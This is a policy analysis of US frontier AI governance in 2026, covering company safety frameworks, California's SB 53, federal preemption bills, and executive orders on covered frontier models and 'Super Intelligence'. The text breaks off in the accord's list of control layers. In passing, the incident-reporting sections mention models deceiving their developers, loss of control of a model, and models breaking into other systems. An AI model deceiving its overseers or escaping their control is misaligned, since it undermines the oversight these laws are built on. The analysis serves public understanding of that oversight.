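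Google DeepMind and Meta revised their existing frameworks in April 2026. Google DeepMind added a fuller account of its risk process, a glossary and a section on governance, a subject SB 53 requires frameworks to cover. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judged the update an improvement but called the governance section "thin". The section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but names no committee or official. Meta added loss of control as a third area of risk, reports on each major release, a whistleblower channel, and summaries for "relevant authorities" of the danger from models it uses internally. Meta does not credit SB 53 for these additions, but the law has similar requirements on all four points, and the resemblance is too close to be a coincidence.

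Companies can revise these documents as often as they like. METR's index *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, and Anthropic keeps its old versions public with a log of changes. But it also makes it hard to know which promises will still be in place when a dangerous model arrives.

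### Why the word survived

The term "frontier" may have survived because it suits the companies. It is flattering, and Cohere and Nvidia use it for policies that are only partly about the dangers it stood for in 2023. It also limits their obligations. A company that reserves its most thorough tests for frontier models has an interest in deciding which models qualify, and Google DeepMind's definition leaves that decision almost entirely to Google.

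Companies may also keep using the term because outside commitments tie them to it. Meta's old framework cited the Seoul commitments, which the company had signed, and used their definition of frontier AI. SB 53 then made "frontier AI framework" a legal term, and a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has duties under the law whatever it calls its models.

The dates support a mixture of the two explanations. Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the companies signed at Seoul and more than a year before SB 53, so it cannot have chosen the title because of the law. Anthropic and OpenAI had left "frontier" out of the titles of their voluntary policies for years, but used it when they wrote documents for regulators. The law probably accounts for those two titles. It does not force companies to keep the word, however.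 Meta dropped it from the title of its framework three months after SB 53 took effect, though this did not free the company from the duties that came with the legal category.

When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as models improved or competition grew. Two months later, it dropped its own unconditional commitment to hold back models it could not make safe. It published an explanation, so the change did not strictly contradict its prediction. But the commitment was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, and SB 53 requires a company to follow only the framework it has published under the law. A developer can therefore keep its most demanding promises in a document that the attorney general has little power to enforce under SB 53.

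OpenAI's two documents show that this can also work in the public's favour. In April 2025 the company reserved the right to release a critical-risk model if a rival did so first. The release rule in its Frontier Governance Framework has no such exception. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. The company still decides what is acceptable, and could take its rivals into account when it does. But SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow this framework, and breaking the rule could bring a civil penalty.

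## Federal attempts to override the state laws

Since 2025, the Trump administration and members of Congress have tried several times to override state AI laws, including SB 53, with federal law (preemption). None of these attempts had succeeded by early December 2026. The earliest would have replaced the state rules with almost nothing. Two House proposals from the summer of 2026 would replace the state frontier AI laws with federal duties, using California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word.

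### The moratorium of 2025

Republicans in Congress put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the ban would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that limit or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but not laws that make AI easier to build or use. Negotiators shortened the ban to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

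No governor had signed a frontier AI law at that point. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act a few weeks earlier, and California's was still considering SB 53. The moratorium's wording would have covered both, though it did not single out frontier laws. The lopsided vote is weak evidence of what senators thought of such laws, because the moratorium would also have blocked far more familiar rules, such as those on chatbots for children.

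Republican leaders soon tried again. In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were circulating new language. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill but gave up in December. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, called the measure "controversial", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

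### The order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force would have to persuade a court that a state law violated the Constitution or conflicted with an existing federal law, and Congress had passed no law on frontier models that SB 53 could conflict with. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since then, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws.

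The order criticised only one state law by name, Colorado's, which deals with discrimination by automated systems. But it also directed the Commerce Department to identify laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of disclosure requirements, so frontier laws were possible targets, though not the main one.

The Justice Department does not seem to have sued over California's law or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. Addicting Info's October overview, *Who gets to regulate AI?*, treats Colorado's law as the test case. A suit over the RAISE Act would also have been early, since that law takes effect only in January 2027. The administration's change of direction may have mattered too. By June 2026 it was asking frontier developers to show their models to the government, which would have made it awkward to argue in court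 that California's law required too much.

### The recommendations of March 2026

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and set a minimally burdensome national standard. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states could still enforce general laws (including those that protect children and consumers), control zoning for AI infrastructure, and decide how they use AI themselves in areas such as policing and schools. The White House said states should not regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

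This distinction between AI development and everything else made frontier laws a much clearer target for federal override than they had been in December. SB 53 governs how a developer assesses and secures a model, often before anyone outside the company can use it, whereas a law on hiring software mainly governs how businesses use AI.

The argument has some force, because a weapon built with a Californian model could kill people anywhere, and a developer cannot sensibly train one model for Illinois and another for Texas. But these are reasons for a federal law on frontier models, and the administration was asking for as light a law as possible.

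### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first serious proposal for such a law. On 4 June 2026 they released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Most of its 269 pages deal with jobs, cybersecurity and research, but the first part would create federal rules for frontier developers.

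The federal draft adopts California's thresholds of 10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million in annual revenue for a large frontier developer. Its main change is to count a company as a frontier developer only if the company and its affiliates had combined revenue above $50 million in the previous year. A start-up that had spent $150 million training a model but sold almost nothing would have to file reports under all three state laws but not under the draft.

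The federal draft's copying of the state laws was probably deliberate. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law, and it suggested that Congress could use those laws as a blueprint. The draft would "nationalize" the states' model, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

#### Transparency and incidents

The draft would give large frontier developers a year to publish a framework much like the one SB 53 requires. All frontier developers would have to publish a report with each new model. The draft would also let the Secretary of Commerce make rules about the "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" for assessing catastrophic risk. This would be a considerable change from SB 53, which leaves the thresholds to the companies.

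The draft sets the same deadlines as California for reporting a critical safety incident, normally 15 days, but its definition of an incident includes any loss of control of a frontier model and any failure of its safeguards, even if nobody is hurt. Unlike SB 53, the draft would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. However, it leaves out models that deceive their developers, which SB 53 includes.

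The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. For most continuing violations, this looks stricter than the state laws. A company that failed to publish a framework for 30 days could owe $30 million, while a California court might well treat the same failure as one violation, with a fine of at most $1 million. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the federal limit may be less strict, because the state laws do not clearly limit fines for a continuing violation to $1 million a day.

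#### Audits and CAISI

An "independent verification organization", a private auditor with a federal licence, would review each large frontier developer every six months. The auditor would check compliance, as in Illinois, but also judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough, which no state law requires.

They would apply a standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which a developer meets if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model had a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. On a simple reading, the expected harm is $1 billion, and the model would pass if its expected benefits were worth more. A popular model could easily pass this test and still be quite dangerous, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability.

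The draft would also protect auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had reviewed, unless they committed wilful misconduct. Few firms might accept the work without this protection, but it removes one reason to be careful, so the draft would rely on the threat of losing their licence instead.

CAISI would issue those licences, and the draft would give the centre a statutory basis and up to $100 million a year for three years. The centre would receive incident reports and audits, refer violations to the attorney general, and recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2028. One clause fits poorly with this role because it bars any government from regulating an activity using information that companies give CAISI about it. A developer might cite this clause to keep an audit out of court.

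#### The three-year freeze

The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". General laws would still apply, as would rules about what happens once a model is released. California's suit against OpenAI, which relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, could probably have gone ahead.

According to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill makes no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. The document also listed a California law on disclosing training data and part of the state's watermarking law, so the freeze would extend beyond laws on catastrophic risk.

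The boundary would be hard to apply. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a model, and California could argue that this regulates release rather than development. The Future of Privacy Forum sees the same difficulty with chatbot laws that affect how a company trains or tests its model.

Timing is a more serious weakness. Developers would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor, but the draft apparently does not delay the freeze. For up to a year, states could not enforce their framework requirements and the federal one would not yet apply. The federal duties and the freeze would both expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them, so the federal requirement would last only about two years.

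The freeze also covers all AI models, while the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. The draft would keep the states' category in federal law but prevent the states from correcting it. For example, if California lowered its threshold to 10^25 because smaller models had become dangerous, the draft would block the new rule without imposing federal duties on those models.

### The FRONTIER Act

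Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill on 23 July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting). The attack on Hugging Face had just become public, and Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Like the June draft, the bill would require reports of such a loss of control, and it adds deception to the list of incidents.

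| Subject | Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Basic duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $50 million | All frontier developers |
| Published framework | Annual revenue above $500 million | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
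| Compliance audit | Every six months | Every year |
| Review of whether safeguards are adequate | Every six months, for all large developers | Continuing, for developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
| Main federal body | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Power to suspend a model | None | Secretary of Commerce |
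| State laws overridden | Those on developing any AI model, for three years | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, with no end date |

The bill partly fixes a weakness in the state laws by measuring spending as well as revenue. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion on AI in three years and earned $60 million would have to publish a framework under the bill, but not under SB 53.

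The bill is less flexible about compute, because the Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. Yet under the same provision, the threshold should cover the models that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account advances in algorithms. If better algorithms make smaller models dangerous, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to include them. The same limit might affect California's definition, since SB 53 favours alignment with any federal one.

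#### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing and then go to a federal court in Washington. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

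The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, these definitions would let the Secretary act whenever such a chance exists, even if the disaster itself is years away. The bill would also bar all federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model on these grounds in any other way.

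#### What states could still do

The bill would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes this as overriding new state laws, which would leave SB 53 in force. But "new" could also mean additional to the federal duties, and "enforce" implies that existing laws are covered, since a state can only enforce a law it already has. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, which settles what the sponsors meant, though a court might still read it differently.

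The narrower wording leaves states more room than the June draft did in one respect, because it covers only state rules on transparency, audits and incidents. That excludes a ban on releasing dangerous models, such as the one New York removed from the RAISE Act, and a state power to shut down a model, which Newsom's officials recommended in November 2026. A developer would no doubt argue that such laws conflict with the federal scheme anyway, and it might win. SB 53's whistleblower protections also appear to fall outside the three areas, which matters because the federal bill has no section on whistleblowers.

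### The Senate draft

In September 2026 Reuters reported that Thune was negotiating another bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not published the bill's text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms that Reuters learned from Senate aides and others close to the talks.

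The bill would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how far this power should go or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts on testing. The bill would also override state AI laws, though it is unclear which ones.

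The senators' proposal would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities", and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. That sounds more like the Seoul definition than California's, since probably more than three companies have passed California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Without a text, it is unclear whether the senators would use a compute threshold.

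The duty of care resembles the bans on risky releases that California and New York dropped. Two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senate Republican leaders were discussing a requirement at least as strong, in a bill that would also override the weaker laws the states had enacted instead.

### Supporters and opponents

Safety groups mostly objected to preemption rather than to the federal duties. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling". His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

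The draft does fairly well by that test on frontier models, since its audits and incident reports go further than California's. It does badly on later state laws, where Carson's point about a ceiling is accurate. The Institute for Law & AI similarly called the draft the best federal proposal so far for governing frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

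The sponsors argued that developers need one national standard. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasted the FRONTIER Act with "a fifty-state patchwork". Three state laws covered frontier models, and all three used the same definition, so the argument was mainly about what other states might do next.

Both parties were divided. Three Democrats and three Republicans sponsored the June draft, but the House Democrats' own commission on AI found it inadequate for the size of the problem, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the FRONTIER Act imperfect but supported it because he thought it could pass.

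There is little evidence of the companies' positions. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* cites opposition from "some in industry" as one reason many observers thought the draft was unlikely to pass. OpenAI and Anthropic had both supported the Illinois audit law, so they may object less to federal audits than to being judged on whether their safeguards are adequate.

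State officials kept legislating. Pritzker signed the Illinois law a month after the June draft came out, and Newsom's November recommendations cover outside testing and incident reporting, two subjects the FRONTIER Act would bar states from regulating. In return for overriding state laws, both House proposals would let state attorneys general opt in to receive developers' reports and sue under the federal law, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would block or pause a state's lawsuit.

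### After the November 2026 elections

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and does not seem to have moved since. The Senate negotiators do not seem to have published their bill.

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight, but expects the patchwork of state laws to remain for now. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, agrees that the new members want strict rules but notes that any bill must survive a presidential veto, and hopes this will produce a light law.

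Trump and congressional Democrats could strike a bargain. Trump has sought preemption since 2025 and now needs Democratic votes to get it. Democrats who want binding duties for frontier developers need his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The House bills already combine preemption with binding duties. If they are not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and have to start again, though their sponsors could reintroduce them with few changes. The RAISE Act and the first parts of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027.

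## The 2026 federal orders on "covered frontier models" and "Super Intelligence"

On 2 June 2026, while Congress was still debating preemption, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a federal category, the "covered frontier model", for AI models with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency uses a secret test to decide what level of ability counts. Developers choose whether to take part. In September Trump told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", but the safety accord he signed with six companies that day still applies to "frontier models".

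### Why the administration wanted a category

Anthropic's decision in April to limit the release of Mythos Preview left federal officials with the problem of getting the strongest models to defenders before criminals and foreign spies had them. Hospitals, banks and government departments all run software with undiscovered flaws, and a model that finds them quickly helps whoever uses it first. Someone who dislikes AI regulation could still want advance notice for that reason.

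Trump presented the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), as a continuation of his earlier policy. In it, he takes credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers and rejects "overly burdensome regulation". He then adds that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations".

The claim of continuity is partly fair. Biden's reporting duty applied to any sufficiently large training run, before anyone knew whether the model would be dangerous. A model counts as a covered frontier model only if testing demonstrates its abilities, which fits Lutnick's 2025 instruction that CAISI concentrate on "demonstrable risks". But the administration now wanted to learn about powerful models before the public could use them, which had been a large part of the purpose of the rules it revoked. The Congressional Research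 Service notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's.

"Frontier AI Regulation", the 2023 white paper, called for governments to prepare early because dangerous abilities might appear abruptly. Trump's officials waited until one had appeared and then gave themselves 60 days to design a response, although they already had CAISI's voluntary testing to build on.

### The draft withdrawn in May

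Trump had been expected to sign an earlier version in May but withdrew it on the 21st. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, reports that the draft would have required developers to submit covered models for a 90-day review before release. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly wanted 14 days. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, reportedly lobbied the president directly. The White House had not confirmed these details, so they are best treated as hearsay.

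A ninety-day review could have taken up the whole interval between two of OpenAI's main models, the full version of GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026) describes "visible disagreement inside the administration" and a final order narrower than many in Washington had expected.

### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 of the order, on frontier models, put the Treasury, the Department of Defense (which the order calls the Department of War) and the Department of Homeland Security in charge and gave them a deadline of 1 August.

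Their first task was to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a set of secret tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Only these capabilities count, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. By contrast, Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk both include biological weapons.

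The Director of the NSA sets the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. NIST, whose CAISI is the government's main civilian tester of AI models, advises on the scheme as a whole, but the NSA director does not have to consult it about the threshold.

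The NSA is well qualified to judge a model's hacking ability, but it also has an interest in the result. Its spies exploit software flaws, and the order would give the government early access to models that are unusually good at finding them. The order calls for "appropriate" limits on how officials use the models but doesn't specify any.

The officials also had to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". For example, a company that planned to give a model to banks on 1 October could give officials access from the start of September and release it to the public in November. The order doesn't require officials to finish their tests in that time or set a procedure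 for handling a model that alarms them.

The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to let defenders, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, use a model to find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar one. To support this, the order also requires the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs, though the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for this in its 2027 budget. CISA must help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use AI security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

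California's law imposes duties on developers of frontier models. Under the order, the government also wants to give selected users access to covered models, a use of the category that the state laws' definition lacks.

Under its last clause, section 3 does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Next Web reported that companies could decline to take part without penalty. But the clause limits only section 3, and a later provision preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. An official who wanted to restrict a model could still look for authority in those laws.

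### The memorandum of 5 June

Three days after signing the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on the government's own use of AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs military and intelligence agencies to make "the most advanced frontier models broadly available" to their staff. The systems they adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum also directs agencies, including the NSA's AI Security Center, to help companies protect data centres and advanced AI, for instance through joint testing and information sharing.

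"Frontier" here describes something the government wants to acquire. The memorandum and the order support each other, since an agency that tests a model's hacking skill may also be a customer for that skill. They also conflict, because the Pentagon will want strong models quickly, while a careful examiner may want more than 30 days to examine them.

### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The government restricted a model within two weeks after the order. On 16 June the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the previous week's "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

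The Congressional Research Service, apparently writing about the same episode on 9 July, describes the government as "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. That sounds broader than a ban on foreigners. A company that cannot reliably check its users' nationality may have to cut off everyone to comply with such a ban, which could explain the difference.

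The Research Service does not say what legal authority was used for the suspension or how it turned out. Executive Order 14409 is an unlikely basis, because its review is voluntary and officials had not yet designed the framework. Export control law is a better guess, because it can restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology even inside the United States, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the administration's measures that month as limits on "the public release and export of frontier AI models".

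OpenAI received similar but milder treatment. Stratfor reports that on 26 June the company confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. This arrangement closely resembled the order's trusted-partner stage, but came five weeks before the framework was due. OpenAI released the full model in July.

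Stratfor warned that such moves could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. A delay of a few weeks seems unlikely to have either effect. A sudden ban on foreign users is more damaging, because businesses abroad may hesitate to depend on a model that the US government can cut off.

### A secret test and a published number

SB 53 and Executive Order 14409 both single out "frontier" models, but they differ considerably in how a developer learns whether a rule applies to it.

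| Question | California SB 53 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model count? | More than 10^26 training operations | Its score in classified tests of hacking ability |
| Who knows the threshold? | Everyone | The NSA and the people it chooses to tell |
| When can the developer find out? | Before training | When the government answers its question about a particular model |
| Can outsiders check? | Only by estimating compute, unless the developer discloses it | No |
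| Who settles a dispute? | A court, if the attorney general sues | The Director of the NSA |
| What follows? | Legal duties, with fines for large developers | An invitation to give the government early access |

The order's test is the more sensible one in principle because it measures the danger itself. It therefore avoids Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that small models may be as dangerous as large ones. The NSA's threshold would cover a small model with exceptional hacking skill, if the agency tested it, but not a huge model that was poor at hacking.

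There is also a good reason to keep the tests secret. If the tasks were published, developers could train a model on them, which would make its score meaningless, and the tasks might reveal unfixed flaws or the NSA's own methods. This is a weaker reason to hide the threshold, because officials could describe in general terms what a covered model can do, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do in their safety frameworks, without publishing the tests.

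As the order is written, a developer depends on the government for both the rule and the assessment of its model. Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they could withhold them from a particular company. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that companies wanted to know early whether models they were already building were likely to count as covered.

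A company that disagrees with the label has few options. The order provides no appeal process, and its standard closing clause creates no right to enforce it against the government in court. This hardly matters if participation is truly voluntary, because a company can refuse and a court would probably see no injury to remedy. It matters much more if the government uses the label to pressure companies, as it did with GPT-5.6 before it had defined the label.

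Anyone who suspects that a company has ignored SB 53 can compare its published documents with the statute, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's. Outsiders could not make a similar complaint about a covered frontier model, because they would not know that the model was covered, what the company had agreed to or what the tests had found.

### The framework nobody published

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Companies went to the White House the next day to discuss it. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had seen no details before that meeting. This is a little odd, because the order had called for developers to help design the framework. They may still have had some influence, because Forlini (2026) described the text under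 discussion as a current draft. Fortune (2026) reported two days later that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement.

The White House decided not to publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which policymakers had expected to see. An official told Axios that the framework's unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". According to Fortune, the main things the public and much of the industry still did not know were which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were, and who the trusted partners would be.

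#### What leaked

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) nonetheless reported part of the definition. According to the article, the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security. "Closed-source" means that the developer keeps the model's weights private. Axios' sources said that "state-of-the-art" had no clear definition.

If this is accurate, the framework changed the category considerably. The order mentions only cyber capability, but the framework seems to add a comparison with other models, as the Seoul definition does. This creates a familiar problem, because a model that passes the hacking threshold in August may no longer be state of the art if three better ones appear by December, even though it can still do everything it could in August.

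The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on security grounds. A company can monitor a closed model after release, block users who misuse it and withdraw it if necessary. Once an open model's weights are public, nobody can take them back, and users can remove the safeguards. Review before release would therefore be more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. The exclusion fits the administration's support for open models, set out in its 2025 Action Plan, and spares small open-source projects a review they might struggle to manage. But the NSA ought to hear first from any project that produces a model with dangerous hacking capabilities.

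#### Who gains from the secrecy

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. Semafor wrote that companies that were not at the meeting might have to decide whether to opt in without having read the terms.

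The order softens this slightly by letting any developer ask whether its model qualifies. But a small laboratory would be asking to join a scheme whose terms it could not read, though its largest competitors had. Vance's complaint that onerous regulation favours incumbents applies rather well to this framework, though it did not apply to Biden's reporting duty.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that US allies were also uncertain about the framework. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked whether it prevented companies from sharing their models with other governments. The answer matters most to Britain, whose AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access and relies on the same American companies to grant it.

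The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner's article appeared. It does not seem to have been published since.

### Is it a licensing system?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Conner's article also describes it as de facto licensing.

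The best evidence for this view comes from June, when the president signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. Within four weeks, his administration had stopped foreigners from using one company's model and pressed another company to restrict its own. A developer that watched both events would think carefully before refusing an invitation to show its next model to the NSA. The Research Service raises the same point less directly when it suggests that Congress consider how the Anthropic suspension affects companies' willingness to comply.

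The term "licensing" is still somewhat too strong, because a licensing system forbids release without approval and no published rule does that. OpenAI released the full GPT-5.6 within weeks of restricting it. The government has shown that it can delay a release and cut off some users, but not that it can block a release permanently.

Informal, private pressure is worse than a licence in that it gives companies little to comment on or appeal against. Biden's Commerce Department, by contrast, sought public comment on its plan for quarterly reports, and a company that disliked the final rule could have sued. Informal pressure also tends to favour companies on good terms with the White House, and those relationships might change with a new president or a dispute.

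The scheme could miss a lot even if every invited company cooperates. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short, and notes that a government store of sensitive information about models would attract hackers. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Because the framework is unpublished, the public has to trust both that the tests are good and that someone acts on the results.

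### "Super Intelligence"

In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly in September, Trump argued that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, on 29 September, and Stanciuc found no other consultation cited in it.

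The order applies the term "Super Intelligence" to all AI. It keeps the definition already in federal law, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set, so for federal purposes the term now includes email spam filters. AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task, which many of them consider the most dangerous kind of AI.

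The law firm Wiley reports in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, to the "maximum extent permitted by law". Existing statutes, regulations, contracts, grants and earlier presidential orders keep their wording. Executive Order 14409 therefore still refers to "AI models", and the new name does not change the NSA's threshold or any company's duties.

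Changing the law would require Congress. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence and consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November, and no proposal seems to have become public by early December. If the new definition covered only very capable systems, federal law would have its own term for something like frontier AI. If Kratsios keeps the present scope, the new term will not distinguish powerful systems from other AI.

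#### How agencies have used the name

Wiley reports that by 2 October NIST, which writes the government's voluntary AI standards, had posted a notice that it "is working to update its communications" to include the new term. Wiley also describes Kratsios's speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September, six days before the order, as being about progress in SI. The firm expected the term to spread to procurement documents and official guidance.

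There is little sign of wider use so far. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order appeared on a web page whose menu still had a link titled "Lead the World in AI".

Wiley mainly worries that federal terms could diverge from those in industry standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. For frontier models this is mostly a nuisance, because California, New York and Illinois define them by training compute, and a model still meets those definitions if a federal official calls it "SI". The federal terms are more likely to confuse readers, who may reasonably assume that a federal report on super intelligence is about the most advanced systems when it is about ordinary office software.

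### The White House accord

On the day he signed the renaming order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with representatives of six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord's safety measures are for companies that train and deploy "frontier models", despite the accord's title. The order had applied "super intelligence" to all AI, which left the government without a separate term for the most capable systems, and "frontier" was still available.

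The accord recommends four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. The risks include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The company should also make sure that its models do not break into other people's systems.
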